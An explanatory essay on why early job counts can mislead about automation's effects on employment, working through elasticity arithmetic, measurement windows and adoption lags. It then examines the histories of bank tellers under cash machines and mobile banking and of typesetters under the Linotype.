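# How long automation takes to change employment, and what early data on AI can show

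## How automation changes employment, and why the window matters

Automation is the use of a machine or program to do a task that a worker did before. Some trades have nonetheless grown for decades while machines took over more of their work, and have shrunk only later. Job counts taken soon after a new machine arrives have therefore often been misleading about whether employment would eventually rise or fall. The same problem applies to artificial intelligence (AI), because data on its effects cover only a few years. Bank tellers, typesetters, telephone operators and warehouse workers offer longer histories for comparison.

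### Tasks and jobs

A job is a bundle of tasks, or pieces of work, that an employer pays one person to do. *Automation and New Tasks* (Acemoglu and Restrepo, 2019) explains labor demand in terms of tasks. In its example, making a shirt takes design, spinning, weaving, dyeing, accounting, transport and sales, and a firm can use people or capital (machines and software) for each. Automation moves a task from people to capital, and the effect on the job depends on the tasks that remain.

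Radiology is often used to illustrate how automation affects employment. In 2016 the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton told a conference that people should stop training as radiologists, because AI would read scans better within five or perhaps ten years. Ten years later, American regulators have cleared more than 500 AI imaging products and hospitals are short of radiologists, according to Matt Robinson's *Why Hasn’t AI Broken the Job Market Yet?* in Chicago Booth Review. An aging population explains part of the shortage, so the shortage doesn't prove that AI created the demand. Robinson distinguishes the task of reading a scan from the job of radiology, which also includes checking findings against a patient's history, judging urgency and signing reports.

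Automation's effect on employment in an occupation depends a good deal on how many of its tasks a machine can do. In *Technology and Labor Markets*, Schmidt, Seegmiller and colleagues (2025) compared the text of patents with descriptions of the tasks in American occupations from the mid-nineteenth century on. Employment fell in occupations whose tasks were, on average, similar to what new technology did. Among occupations with the same average similarity, those where it was concentrated in a few tasks did better, because workers could move their time to the rest. For example, a program that files expense reports gives an academic economist more time for economics, but an automatic telephone exchange does nearly everything an operator did.

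Automation rarely eliminates an entire occupation. Bessen (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Jobs*, followed the 271 occupations in the 1950 American census to 2010 and found only one, elevator operator, whose disappearance he could attribute largely to automation. An occupation can lose most of its workers and still appear in the census, however, so this result does not rule out large job losses.

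Forecasts of AI's effect on employment often start from AI exposure, a score for how far AI could do an occupation's tasks, or how far people already use it for them. Court reporters rank among the five most exposed occupations on some measures, but most jurisdictions require a human to certify each transcript (Richmond 2026, *The AI jobs transition framework*, a report for OpenAI). A high score for what AI could do is little evidence of adoption, meaning actual use by firms or workers rather than availability.

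### Displacement, demand expansion and new work

Displacement is the fall in demand for labor in the tasks a machine takes over. Demand expansion and new work can offset it. Demand expansion is the extra sales, and so the extra work, that follow when automation makes a product cheaper or better. New work means jobs or uses of labor that did not exist before the automation.

The balance between displacement and demand expansion depends largely on how much money automation saves. Acemoglu and Restrepo argue that the machines to worry about are mediocre ones, which they call "so-so technologies", such as automated customer service. A machine that is only slightly cheaper than a worker still displaces that worker, but it barely lowers the price of the product, so sales grow little. The same machine can therefore do more for employment where wages are high, because it saves more there.

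New work is harder to measure. *New Frontiers* (Autor, Chin and colleagues, 2024) compares successive editions of the index that the US Census Bureau uses to classify the job titles people write on their forms. "Airplane designer" entered in 1950, "conference planner" in 1990 and "technician, wind turbine" in 2010. The paper estimates that roughly 60 percent of American employment in 2018 was in titles added since 1940. The estimate is approximate because the Bureau does not count the people under each detailed title, so the paper assumes that if a third of an occupation's titles were new, a third of its workers held them. An MIT summary of the same team's newer research puts 18 percent of American workers between 2011 and 2023 in jobs introduced since 1970. The later starting date must explain some of the difference.

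New work may not appear where old work disappeared, or go to the same people. Autor and colleagues separated patents that resemble workers' tasks, which they treat as automation, from patents that resemble an occupation's output and so may extend it. Only the second kind predicted new job titles. In *What Makes New Work Different from More Work?* (2026), the same economists found that younger and more educated workers do a disproportionate share of new work, so older workers whose tasks machines have taken over may gain little from it.

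Acemoglu and Restrepo estimate that, across the whole American economy, displacement lowered labor demand by 0.48 percent a year between 1947 and 1987, while new tasks raised it by 0.47 percent. Between 1987 and 2017, the figures were 0.70 and 0.35 percent. They infer both effects from changes in labor's share of each industry's income that wages and the cost of capital cannot explain, so anything else that lowered that share would be counted as automation. Still, someone who studied only the first forty years would have found that the two effects nearly cancelled out, and would have had no warning that this would change.

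### The accounting

Employment in an industry equals output times labor per unit of output. If L is employment, Q output and a the labor each unit takes, then

L = Q × a.

Automation lowers a, the labor needed per unit of output. Whether employment, L, falls depends on how much output, Q, rises, which depends on how buyers respond to lower prices. The price elasticity of demand, e, measures that response. If e is 1.5, a 1 percent fall in price raises sales by about 1.5 percent.

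Suppose that labor is the only cost and that competition keeps the price equal to cost. The price is then the wage times a, and with a steady wage it falls in step with a. If e is constant, output is proportional to a^(−e). Multiplying by a gives employment proportional to

a^(1−e).

Suppose a machine halves the labor needed for each unit, and the price halves too. If e is 1.5, sales rise to about 2.83 times their old level, and employment rises to about 1.41 times its old level because each unit takes half the labor. If e is 0.5, sales rise to only 1.41 times their old level and employment falls to about 0.71 of what it was. If e is exactly 1, employment does not change. Because the machine is the same in all these cases, Tadepalli (2026) argues in *There's no such thing as pro-worker AI* that its effect on labor depends on the economy and cannot be determined from the technology alone.

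The simple formula assumes that labor is the only cost, so it overstates how much automation lowers prices and raises sales. If wages make up 40 percent of the cost and other costs don't change, halving the labor needed per unit cuts the price by only 20 percent. With an elasticity of 1.5, sales then rise by about 40 percent and employment falls by about 30 percent, whereas the simple formula predicts a 41 percent rise in employment. Elasticity would have to be at least about 3.1 to keep employment from falling. Sales grow even less if a firm keeps the saving as profit. Better quality has the opposite effect, since it can raise sales without any change in price.

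In *Why AI hasn’t killed software developer jobs*, Bessen (2026) estimates that output per American developer grew 6.0 percent a year from 2022 through 2025, while real software output grew about 9.3 percent a year. Because total output grew faster than output per developer, this implies that the number of developers grew about 3 percent a year. That number reached a record 2.5 million in February 2026. Bessen calls the series short and only suggestive.

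Whether other professions resemble software is in dispute. Fortune (2026) asked whether lower prices for legal memos and financial models will lead people to buy work they couldn't afford before, or whether buyers already had most of what they wanted. To estimate this, Richmond asked GPT-5.4, a language model, how much sales in each occupation would respond to a 10 percent price cut over two to three years. The model's estimates were elasticities of 0.3 to 0.45 for teachers and 0.8 for home health aides, with software developers and graphic designers among the highest. Richmond offers the model's guesses only as rough indicators.

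An occupation can also shrink while its industry grows. Fortune notes that accounting software sharply reduced bookkeeping jobs while the accounting industry grew. Demand for accounting services had expanded, but the extra work was in tasks done by other workers.

### Why jobs can grow first and fall later

Elasticity can change over time, and James Bessen, an economist at Boston University, uses this to explain why industries rise and decline. He starts from the French engineer Jules Dupuit's 1844 observation that people value some uses of a good more than others. When cloth is expensive, a family buys one set of clothes. As the price falls, it buys a second set, and later curtains. While cloth is still too expensive for most uses, each price cut lets people afford many more of them, and sales rise sharply. Once most of those needs are met, further cuts add little to sales. So e starts above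 1 and ends below it, and employment rises and then falls even if the machines improve at a constant pace.

For example, in a hypothetical trade, the labor needed per unit halves every twenty years, while the elasticity of demand drops from 1.5 to 1 and then to 0.5.

| Year | Elasticity in the previous 20 years | Labor per unit | Output | Employment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 1 | 100 | 100 |
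| 20 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 283 | 141 |
| 40 | 1 | 0.25 | 566 | 141 |
| 60 | 0.5 | 0.125 | 800 | 100 |

Accurate job counts can support different conclusions about the technology, depending on which years are compared. Between year 0 and year 20, it appears to create jobs. Between year 40 and year 60, it appears to destroy nearly a third of them, and between year 0 and year 60, it appears to have no effect.

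During the nineteenth century, output per worker in American cotton textiles grew nearly thirtyfold, but consumption of cotton cloth grew a hundredfold, and employment rose sharply. Employment later fell. Makers of broadwoven cloth employed more than 300,000 production workers in 1958 and 16,000 in 2011. By Bessen's rough estimates, the elasticity of demand fell from 2.13 in 1810 to 0.02 in 1995 for cotton, from 3.49 in 1860 to 0.16 in 1982 for steel, and from 6.77 in 1910 to 0.15 in 2007 for cars.

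Bessen's demand curves fit the historical record closely, but he fitted them to the whole record, including the decline. An economist in 1900 would have had data only for the rising half of cotton's curve and would have had to guess the rest. The model also leaves out close substitutes and new products, and foreign competition pushed employment below his estimates in textiles after 1995 and in steel after 1982. For AI, Bessen limits the framework to the next ten or twenty years. After that, he reasons, markets that respond strongly today may be saturated, and AI may replace some workers completely, so that demand for the product no longer helps them.

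### Reading a count of jobs

The number of people employed at a given date is a stock. Hiring and departures over a period are flows, and flows usually change first. Suppose an insurer has 1,000 clerks, of whom 100 leave each year and are replaced. It buys a program and halves its hiring, so a year later it has 950 clerks. A noisy survey could easily miss that 5 percent fall in employment, even though hiring has fallen by 50 percent.

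Automation affects incumbents, the workers already in an occupation when a machine arrives, differently from entrants, those who would have joined it later. An accounting firm might keep all forty of its bookkeepers but stop hiring the four trainees it used to take on each year. A researcher who followed only the forty would find no harm, because the trainees who were never hired would not appear in the firm's records. However, when Schmidt and colleagues followed age groups through successive American censuses, they found that incumbents in exposed occupations also lost ground, so young people's avoidance of those occupations cannot be the whole explanation.

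Even with a perfect count of jobs, researchers can measure a technology's effect only by comparing that count with the counterfactual, which is what employment would have been without the technology. Nobody can observe the counterfactual, so researchers must estimate it. Suppose a town's clinics employ 200 receptionists before a booking program arrives and 210 afterwards. If the clinics would have employed 240 without the program because the town was growing, the program reduced employment by 30 jobs, even though the number of receptionists rose by ten.

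Researchers often build the counterfactual from a comparison group. This can mislead them if there is a pre-trend, meaning that the difference between the groups was already growing or shrinking before the technology arrived. Suppose two supermarket chains each have 1,000 cashiers. One loses 30 a year for five years, buys self-checkout machines, and loses 30 more the next year, while the other's staff stays the same. The gap between the chains grew by 30 cashiers in the year after the purchase, as it had in each of the five years before.

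The measured effect of automation on employment depends on the measurement window, which is the start date, the end date and the group of workers counted. A hotel chain, for example, might install check-in kiosks in January, hire ten hosts to help guests use them, and cut 60 desk clerks two years later. A count that stops at the first December would show a gain of ten jobs. A count after three years would show a loss of 50, or of 60 if it covers only desk clerks.

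### Three delays

Time enters in another way, because a machine passes through several stages before it can change a count of jobs.

The first delay is between invention and adoption. Early versions may be unreliable, a firm's old equipment may still work, and where wages are low, the savings may not justify the price. Invention itself can be slow. Autor and colleagues trace flows of patents back to breakthroughs two decades earlier.

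Many firms first fit a new machine into the old routine and reorganize the work only later, a delay that outsiders seldom see. If a program saves each of eight clerks an hour a day, it saves one full day's labor, but no job disappears until a manager redistributes the tasks among seven people. During this delay, a survey can accurately show wide adoption and no change in staffing.

After a firm reorganizes work, the effect on employment takes time to become visible. Employers often reduce staff by not replacing people who leave, as the insurer did. Customers need time to notice a lower price and find new uses for the product, so the jobs added by higher demand may come after the jobs lost to automation, or before them if the firm hires for growth before it reorganizes. New kinds of work can take the longest to appear in the statistics, because a job title must become common enough for Census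 Bureau coders to notice it. The Bureau added "sommelier" to its index only in 2010, long after restaurants had begun to employ sommeliers.

The delays vary independently. People have taken up generative AI, which produces text and images, faster than they took up the personal computer or the internet, according to research that Chicago Booth Review cites. Faster adoption doesn't necessarily speed up the redesign of an office or the retirement of its staff. In his preface to Richmond's report, Ronnie Chatterji, OpenAI's chief economist, warns that such lags create a risk of "overstating immediate disruption and understating long-run impact". OpenAI sells generative AI, but the warning follows from the delays themselves.

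## Bank tellers, cash machines and mobile banking

Economists often cite bank tellers as an occupation that grew while machines took over its main task. A cash machine, or automated teller machine (ATM), pays out money and takes deposits, which was much of a teller's work in 1970. The United States nonetheless had about twice as many tellers in 2010 as in 1970, though the number has since fallen by more than a third.

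### Counting tellers, machines and branches

Chemical Bank installed the first American cash machine on Long Island in 1969, and the United States had about 100,000 by 1990, according to the economics blog Conversable Economist. A 2016 research brief from the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy reports that the number quadrupled to about 400,000 between 1995 and 2010, which would mean the country reached 100,000 around 1995, not 1990.

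No single series of teller employment runs from 1970 to the present. The table's 1970 figure comes from a talk by the economist David Autor, *Why are there still so many jobs?*, and the 1980 and 2010 figures come from the MIT brief. All three originate in James Bessen's research. The other figures up to 2020 come from a Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) survey of employers, published in *Occupational Employment and Wages, 2002* and in editions for November 2004, May 2007 and May 2020. The 2025 figure comes from the agency's employment projections, in its handbook entry *Tellers*. The branch counts, from FRED's *Geographical Outreach* (2026), cover commercial banks and exclude their headquarters.

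| Year | Tellers | Source of teller count | Cash machines | Commercial bank branches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1970 | about 250,000 | Bessen | very few | – |
| 1980 | about 500,000 | Bessen | – | – |
| 1995 | – | – | about 100,000 | – |
| 2002 | 526,750 | BLS employer survey | – | – |
| 2004 | 573,740 | BLS employer survey | – | 67,975 |
| 2007 | 607,960 | BLS employer survey | – | 75,868 |
| 2010 | about 550,000 | Bessen | about 400,000 | 80,954 |
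| 2020 | 423,570 | BLS employer survey | – | 75,500 |
| 2024 | – | – | – | 68,436 |
| 2025 | 339,200 | BLS projections | – | – |

The apparent loss of 58,000 tellers between 2007 and 2010 may be partly due to a change of data source. Bessen's chart in *Toil and Technology* (2015) combines census records with the employer survey, and the two count tellers differently. Other sources differ by more. FRED's *Employed full time* (2026), which uses the government's household survey, shows 342,000 full-time tellers in 2007. That is little more than half the jobs in the employer survey, probably because many tellers worked part-time. Data USA's *Tellers*, which uses census survey data, shows only 248,195 tellers in 2024.

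These differences also make the date of the peak uncertain. The employer survey's 2007 figure is the highest in the table, and the number of full-time tellers fell to 338,000 in 2008, but analysts often measure the decline from 2010. All of the counts are consistent with a peak in the late 2000s.

The doubling in the number of tellers since 1970 is weak evidence of how cash machines affected teller jobs, because nearly all of it happened before 1980, when the machines were still rare. Between 1980 and 2010 the number of tellers grew by about 10 percent, and tellers became a smaller share of the American workforce.

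### Shrinking banks in the 1990s

In 1997, an observer would probably have concluded that machines were destroying bank jobs. Craig (1997) reported in *Where Have All the Tellers Gone?*, a Federal Reserve Bank of Cleveland article, that banks had kept hiring through the recessions of the 1970s and 1980s. Bank employment then peaked at 1.5 million in 1989 and was more than 6 percent lower by 1996, even though employment nationwide had grown by 2.5 percent a year since 1992. Some analysts expected banks to lose as many as 400,000 jobs over the next decade.

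Craig concluded that machines and software had reduced bank employment, after ruling out weaker demand and mergers as the main causes. Demand for banking had not fallen, since bank assets grew 15 percent after inflation between 1988 and 1995. Mergers had helped cut the number of banks by more than a fifth, but once Craig allowed for differences in size, loans and prices, an acquisition reduced employment by only 1 or 2 percent. Meanwhile, customers made fewer than 10 million cash machine transactions in 1975, 3.5 billion in 1985 and 10 billion in 1995. Scanners and bookkeeping programs also took over work behind the counter.

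In this argument, technology accounts for whatever the other two causes don't explain. Despite the article's title, the argument covers everyone who worked in banking, so it can't show what happened to tellers in particular. In a companion study, *The long-run demand for labor in the banking industry* (1997), Craig found that technology explained the fall only at large banks. Bessen later linked the same fall to the savings and loan crisis, in which many American mortgage lenders failed.

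Craig found that more than a fifth of bank workers left banking each year between 1988 and 1996, while total employment in the industry fell by only about 1 percent a year. Banks could therefore shrink mostly by leaving a few vacancies unfilled. Among people who had worked mainly in banking the year before, 13.5 percent had jobs in other industries and 2.2 percent were unemployed. More than half of those unemployed had been out of work for at least 26 weeks, so much of the hardship fell on a small group.

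In 1997, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York warned in *Potential employment effects of the restructuring of retail banking* that supermarket branches and telephone banking might reduce employment. But the Bureau of Labor Statistics counted 15 percent more tellers in 2007 than in 2002.

### Bessen's explanation

By March 2015, when Bessen published *Toil and Technology*, the United States had more than 400,000 cash machines and about half a million tellers. He gave two reasons why the machines had not eliminated the job.

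First, cash machines made branches cheaper to run. Between 1988 and 2004, the number of tellers needed for a branch in the average urban market fell from 20 to 13. Banks were competing for market share, so they responded to the lower costs by opening more branches, and the number of urban branches rose by 43 percent.

The other reason was that tellers' work changed. With machines handling much of the cash, tellers spent more time serving customers whose needs a machine couldn't meet, especially small businesses, and selling them profitable services. Bessen describes tellers becoming part of a "relationship banking team". This would make a teller more valuable to a bank, but he doesn't estimate how many jobs it preserved.

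His numbers allow a rough check if we treat branches as the output and tellers per branch as the labor needed per unit. A city with 100 branches and 20 tellers in each would have had 2,000 tellers in 1988. By 2004 it would have had 143 branches with 13 tellers in each, or 1,859 tellers, a fall of 7 percent. The number of branches would have had to grow by 54 percent to keep employment level. New branches therefore offset most but not all of the displacement in urban markets. The growth in the national count must have come from elsewhere, such as smaller towns, or from differences between the sources.

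Bessen reported faster growth in *How Computer Automation Affects Occupations* (2016). Using census surveys, he added up the hours tellers worked and divided by 2,080, the hours in a full-time year. On that measure, the number of tellers had grown by 2.0 percent a year since 2000, much faster than the labor force. Part-time work can't distort this figure, but growth since 2000 includes the recovery from a fall in bank employment that, by Bessen's account, lasted through the 1990s.

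### How much deregulation contributed

Banks also opened branches because changes in the law allowed them to. *The Benefits of Branching Deregulation*, by Jayaratne and Strahan, reports that only 14 states let a bank open branches throughout the state in 1975, and that all but three did by 1990. The federal Riegle-Neal Act then let banks branch nationwide from 1997. Oberfield, Rossi-Hansberg and colleagues attribute to deregulation an increase of roughly 50 percent in the number of branches since the early 1980s. They give this figure in introducing a study of where banks locate, and it does not measure the contribution of cheaper branches. But the increase is large enough to account for all the growth in Bessen's urban markets.

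The effects of cash machines and looser branching laws are hard to separate by timing. Most states had relaxed their branching laws before cash machines spread fastest, so the machines might have driven the later growth. Interstate branching might also have contributed, since it arrived during that spread, and the Cato Institute notes that the number of bank offices per person kept rising afterward. Comparing teller employment in states that deregulated early and late would help separate the two effects, but Bessen's article doesn't include such a comparison.

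The example city ended up with 1,859 tellers, but the number of jobs that cash machines eliminated depends on how many of the 43 extra branches banks would have opened without them. If they would have opened none, the city would have kept its 2,000 tellers, so the machines eliminated 141 jobs. If deregulation alone would have produced all 43, the city would have had 2,860 tellers without the machines, which therefore eliminated 1,001 jobs, or 35 percent. If deregulation alone would have produced half of the new branches, the loss is 571 jobs, or nearly a quarter.

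In the example, cash machines account for the whole fall from 20 tellers per branch to 13, but deregulation may have caused some of it. If rival banks open branches across the street from one another, each branch has fewer customers and needs fewer tellers, with or without machines. Supermarket branches may have lowered the average too. The effects of deregulation and cash machines may also have depended on each other, since permission to open a branch is worth more when the branch is cheap to run. Bessen's numbers are good evidence that new branches cushioned the loss of teller work, but much weaker evidence that cash machines raised the overall demand for tellers.

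### Fewer branches and fewer tellers in each

In February 2015, a month before Bessen's article appeared, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures American bank deposits, announced a study titled *Branch Banking Remains Prevalent Despite the Growth of Online and Mobile Banking*. The FDIC reported that the number of bank offices had fallen only 4.8 percent, from a peak of 99,550 in 2009 to 94,725 in 2014. It found "little evidence" that electronic banking had substantially reduced the need for branches. It noted that branch numbers had also declined after earlier periods of financial distress, including the Great Depression, and that visiting a teller was still the most common way for households to access their accounts in 2013.

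By 2015, more respondents mainly used online banking (36.9 percent) than tellers (28.2 percent), according to the FDIC's next household survey, *Share of U.S. Households without a Bank Account Drops* (2016). By the FDIC's count, the number of offices fell to 91,851 in June 2016 and to just over 76,000 in June 2025, almost a quarter below the peak.

Sources disagree about when branches peaked because they count different institutions. The FDIC's count, which includes savings institutions, peaked in 2009. The commercial bank series peaked in 2012, at 81,798 branches. *The Decline of Bank Branching* (Narayanan, Ratnadiwakara and Strahan, 2025) puts the peak in 2010 and finds that the decline sped up around 2015 and again after the start of the COVID-19 pandemic.

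Mobile banking reduces the need for branches in a way that cash machines did not, because customers can check a balance or move money at home instead of going to a machine, often at a bank. Depositing a check was also a reason to visit a branch until banks could clear checks from images, which let customers deposit them by taking a photograph. Brookings' *Not all robots take your job, some become your co-worker* connects the change to image-based clearing to a 2003 federal law, the Check 21 Act.

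Most of the decline in teller jobs between 2007 and 2020 came from having fewer tellers in each branch, not from branch closures. The number of tellers in the employer survey fell by 30 percent over that period, but commercial banks had almost exactly as many branches in 2020 as in 2007, because closures after 2012 offset earlier openings. Closures mattered more after 2020. The number of commercial bank branches fell by 9 percent between 2020 and 2024, while teller employment fell by about 20 percent between 2020 and 2025.

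Some of those tellers may have changed titles rather than lost their jobs. An official of the American Bankers Association told Bankrate that banks increasingly employ "universal bankers", who work both at the counter and at the desks where customers discuss loans and accounts. When a bank promotes a teller to such a post, the count of tellers falls by one, but the bank still employs the same person. BLS defined a teller in nearly the same words throughout, as someone who receives and pays out money, even as the job changed.

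Retitling can't explain all of the decline in teller jobs, since entrants have fewer openings to apply for. Kiernan, in *The Case of the Vanishing Teller*, a report for the Burning Glass Institute, found that teller employment had fallen by nearly 30 percent since 2010 and job postings for tellers by almost two-thirds. She also found that median pay in the new hybrid roles had dropped from nearly $70,000 in the early 2010s to about $52,000.

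### The smartphone and other explanations

The best evidence that digital banking closed branches comes from comparing branches of the same bank. Narayanan and colleagues started from the deposit franchise, which is the value to a bank of paying depositors less than the market interest rate. Let β be the share of a rise in market rates that the bank passes on to depositors, and r the long-term interest rate. If today's deposits leave the bank over ten years, and running costs are ignored, each dollar of deposits is worth

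(1 − β) × [1 − 1/(1 + r)^10].

When the market interest rate is 2.5 percent, a dollar of deposits is worth about 18 cents to a bank that passes on 17 percent of a change in that rate to its depositors, and about 14 cents to a bank that passes on 34 percent. In some periods, small banks passed on close to the lower share and large banks close to the higher one. Banks pass on more where more residents have degrees and own shares, because these residents move their money more readily when another bank pays more.

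Customers who are sensitive to interest rates also tend to adopt digital banking early. Phone location records show that between 2019 and 2021, visits fell by 31 percent at large banks' branches and by 15 percent at small banks' branches, with steeper falls in the neighborhoods where these customers live. *How Technology Hits Our Local Bank Branches*, a research summary by Narayanan and colleagues, reports that banks recently closed about 5 percent of branches a year where customers were most sensitive to interest rates, and less than 2 percent where they were less sensitive.

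The researchers compared branches of the same bank in the same year, so a bank's general weakness can't explain why it closed one branch and kept another. But this comparison leaves out anything that affected all of a bank's branches at once, so it can't show how much of the national decline technology caused. The researchers also did not observe the use of banking apps, and used education and share ownership as stand-ins.

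Keil and Ongena (2024), in *The demise of branch banking*, are more skeptical that smartphones explain branch closures. Using 26 years of data from 3,143 counties, they compared technology, mergers and banks' financial weakness as explanations, and concluded that no single factor could account for the closures. They measured technology partly by how often banks mentioned it in annual reports. Branches were 29 percent more likely to close if their bank mentioned technology often rather than rarely, and 30 percent more likely if it had many bad loans rather than few. Technology for customers, such as online banking, had a weaker link to closures than technology for processing information inside the bank. Keil and Ongena stress that these are correlations. Annual reports are also only an indirect measure of how customers use their phones.

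Mergers affect which branches close. In the same study, a merged bank's branch was 21 percent more likely to close than other branches, and 215 percent more likely where the merging banks' networks overlapped. But mergers do not explain why the national total of branches began to fall around 2010. The number of insured banks fell from 8,976 in 2004 to 7,658 in 2010, according to the FDIC's *Statistics At A Glance*, while the number of branches was still growing.

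The financial crisis fits the timing of the downturn better. Weak banks close branches to save money, and the FDIC had good historical reasons to expect a temporary decline. But Keil and Ongena found no long-run decline in banks' health to match the long-run loss of branches, and closures accelerated years after the crisis ended.

Low interest rates are a more plausible explanation for branch closures. When the market rate is close to zero, a bank can't pay depositors much less than that, so a branch that gathers deposits earns little. Commercial banks lost about 3,000 branches between 2020 and 2021, when rates were very low, and about 1,000 between 2023 and 2024, after rates had risen. The end of the pandemic could also explain the slowdown. NCRC's *Bank branch trends for 2026 (2nd quarter)* (2026) reported 261 openings and 248 closings, the third quarter in a row with a net gain and the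 first such run since 2009. Customers still bank by phone, so phone banking alone can't determine whether the number of branches rises or falls.

NCRC's figures support a narrower version of the smartphone explanation. Over five quarters, banks opened 19 branches inside supermarkets and other shops and closed 96. Banks built these branches for quick, routine transactions, the kind customers can most easily do on a phone. Nearly all the branches that opened were full-service. Digital banking, on computers as well as phones, is probably the main reason that branches did not recover after the crisis as they had after earlier ones. Mergers and bank finances affected when and where branches closed.

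### Whether the first finding was wrong

Cash machines spread for decades without causing a collapse in teller employment, as Bessen found, and the later decline doesn't change the counts for 1980 or 2010. His causal explanation needed qualifying even before the decline, because deregulation also added branches and his urban figures imply a small loss of jobs.

After cash machines had reduced the number of tellers each branch needed, online and phone banking reduced the number of branches banks needed. But staffing per branch also kept falling, and banks were no longer adding enough branches to make up for it. Even without smartphones, teller employment would have started to fall once banks had opened as many branches as they wanted, much as cotton employment fell once people had enough cloth.

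Treating the result as a forecast was a mistake. In 2016, after branch numbers had been falling for several years, Bessen wrote that the cash machine "may be more a representative example than an exception". BLS now projects that teller employment will fall another 13 percent by 2035, to 294,500. It cites mobile deposits, video kiosks and improved cash machines that can issue debit cards and detect counterfeit money as reasons.

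## Typesetters, from the Linotype to the computer

The Linotype put many typesetters out of work in the mid-1890s, but the trade appears to have recovered within about five years. Computers began to take over the same work in the 1960s, and those jobs did not return. *Chapters on Machinery and Labor*, by the economist George Barnett (1926), reprints a study of the Linotype that he first published in 1904, while the machine was still spreading.

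### Hand composition and the machine

Until the 1880s a compositor, or typesetter, picked metal letters out of a case one at a time and arranged them into lines. After printing, someone had to sort every letter back into its place. Printing presses had become very fast by then, according to the Library of Congress' *The Linotype*, so typesetting held up printing.

Ottmar Mergenthaler, a German-born clockmaker in Baltimore, built a machine that eliminated the need to pick and sort type by hand. An operator typed at a keyboard, and each key released a small mold of a letter. When a line was complete, the machine filled the row of molds with molten metal, which set as a single bar of type. It then returned the molds to storage for the next line.

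The New-York Tribune first used the Linotype in 1886 and had 42 machines by 1889. Few other offices adopted it at first. Barnett's annual figures total only 304 Linotypes manufactured in the United States and Canada from 1887 through 1891, compared with 1,076 in 1895 alone. A count of printers' jobs in 1891, five years after the machine's first use, would therefore have shown almost no effect.

### The estimate of 36,000

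Barnett first estimated "potential displacement", meaning the number of hand compositors it would have taken to do the machines' work. He began with the 7,500 or so Linotypes running in the United States and Canada at the start of 1904. Printers measured their output in ems, an em being a square as wide as the type is high. A Linotype operator set between 4,000 and 6,000 ems an hour, and a hand compositor averaged no more than 1,000, so Barnett counted each machine as equal to four compositors:

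7,500 × 4 = 30,000.

Many offices ran their machines for two or three shifts. A union census found 10,604 operators for 7,129 machines, or about one and a half per machine, which raised the estimate:

30,000 × 1.5 = 45,000.

Finally, operators worked about eight hours a day, while hand compositors had worked about ten. Taking off a fifth for the shorter day gives

45,000 × 0.8 = 36,000.

This was a large number for the trade, since Barnett's figures for women printers imply that the 1900 census counted roughly 106,000 printers and compositors in the United States. The estimate also uses a cautious average speed of 4,000 ems an hour for operators. At 5,000 ems an hour, the same calculation gives 45,000.

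The figure of 36,000 overstates how many printers lost their jobs, because the machines needed about 11,000 operators, nearly all of them printers. Subtracting them leaves a potential loss of about 25,000 jobs. Barnett concluded that actual displacement was far smaller. Much of the work existed only because the Linotype had made printing cheap, and customers would not have ordered as much at the old prices.

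### Fifteen New York offices in 1895

In 1895 William Ferguson, secretary of the New York Typographical Union, reported to the state's labor commissioner on 15 printing offices that had installed a total of 293 Linotypes. The offices employed 1,512 printers before the machines arrived and 968 afterward. They lost 544 jobs, or 36 percent, which is fewer than two jobs per machine.

Barnett gave three reasons why the loss was less than four jobs per machine. Employers put 300 to 400 of their own printers to work as operators. Those operators were still learning and averaged only 3,445 ems an hour. The offices also set more type than before, because newspapers stopped filling space with ready-made plates of text, which they had bought because hand composition was expensive, and editors became more willing to throw away stories already in type.

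His figures allow a rough estimate of how many jobs the extra typesetting saved. At 3,445 ems an hour and eight hours a day, 300 to 400 operators would have done the work of about 830 to 1,100 hand compositors. If the amount of typesetting had not changed, the net loss, after counting the operators' own jobs, would have been about 530 to 700 jobs. The actual loss was 544, so extra typesetting had probably saved no more than about 160 jobs by 1895.

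Ferguson's survey may understate the harm because it has no figure for substitutes, who filled in for regular printers, after the machines came. The offices had also employed 396 of them before the machines came. But a business depression that began in 1893 also caused unemployment, and in October of that year 20 percent of the members of the German-speaking printers' union were out of work. Comparing these offices with similar ones that still set type by hand would have helped separate the effects of the machine from those of the depression, but the survey covered only offices with machines.

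In 1895, more than 5,000 of the machines in Barnett's list had not yet been built. An observer that year could reasonably have expected the Linotype to eliminate a third of printers' jobs wherever it was installed.

### Recovery by 1900

Barnett reports that printers and publishers generally believed newspapers that had bought Linotypes around 1895 employed as many printers by 1900 as they had before. He cites testimony by the president of the International Typographical Union, but had no count to confirm the claim. The national census could not have settled the matter, because it took place in 1890 and 1900, before and after the slump. The Census Bureau's *Comparative Occupation Statistics 1870-1930* also warns that many of its occupation figures from before 1910 are only roughly comparable with later ones.

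Other evidence makes the recovery plausible. Complaints about displacement in the union's journal became much rarer after 1896, although Linotype production stayed above 500 a year. Publishers had bought the first machines mainly to cut costs, but once their rivals had them too, they competed by printing larger newspapers. Book and commercial printers passed much of the saving on to customers. In 1896 the trade journal American Bookmaker complained that they "foolishly give to the public advantages which should accrue to them". Lower prices led customers to order far more printing, which created work, so e in the elasticity formula was above 1.

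The end of the depression must have helped too, and it would have brought back some jobs even without the Linotype. The shorter day also spread the work among more people. In ten large cities, the average union rate for daytime hand composition in 1891 was 39.6 cents per thousand ems, or roughly 40 cents an hour. Machine operators averaged 51 cents an hour in 1904, but they worked eight hours a day instead of ten. Their daily pay was therefore about the same as before, and printers took most of the gain in hourly pay as free time.

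The same book describes a contrasting case, in which demand did not grow enough to protect workers' jobs. Machines for planing building stone spread between 1900 and 1915, and each did the work of seven or eight stonecutters. Cut stone became cheaper, as printing had, but builders were turning to concrete and terra cotta, and sales of stone did not grow. Barnett thought about half of the stonecutters had left the trade by 1915, though he had only rough estimates of how many there had been.

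### Who ran the machines

The recovery helped printers only because they became the operators instead of lower-paid workers. In 1888, when fewer than 100 machines were running, the International Typographical Union advised its local branches to accept the machines and seek the operators' jobs for members. A year later it required employers under its jurisdiction to hire "practical printers" to run them. Local unions accepted lower wages for the weeks a printer spent learning the keyboard, and several of the larger ones bought or rented machines for members to practice on.

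Barnett attributed the outcome to the printers' skill, while union leaders credited the union's strength. One organizer told a federal commission that without the union, typists would have been running the machines. But a Linotype's output depended on its operator's skill, and almost everything a hand compositor knew was still useful at the keyboard. Employers in several cities had tried unskilled operators and given up. Non-union offices, which were free to hire anyone, nearly all chose printers, and so did employers in other countries.

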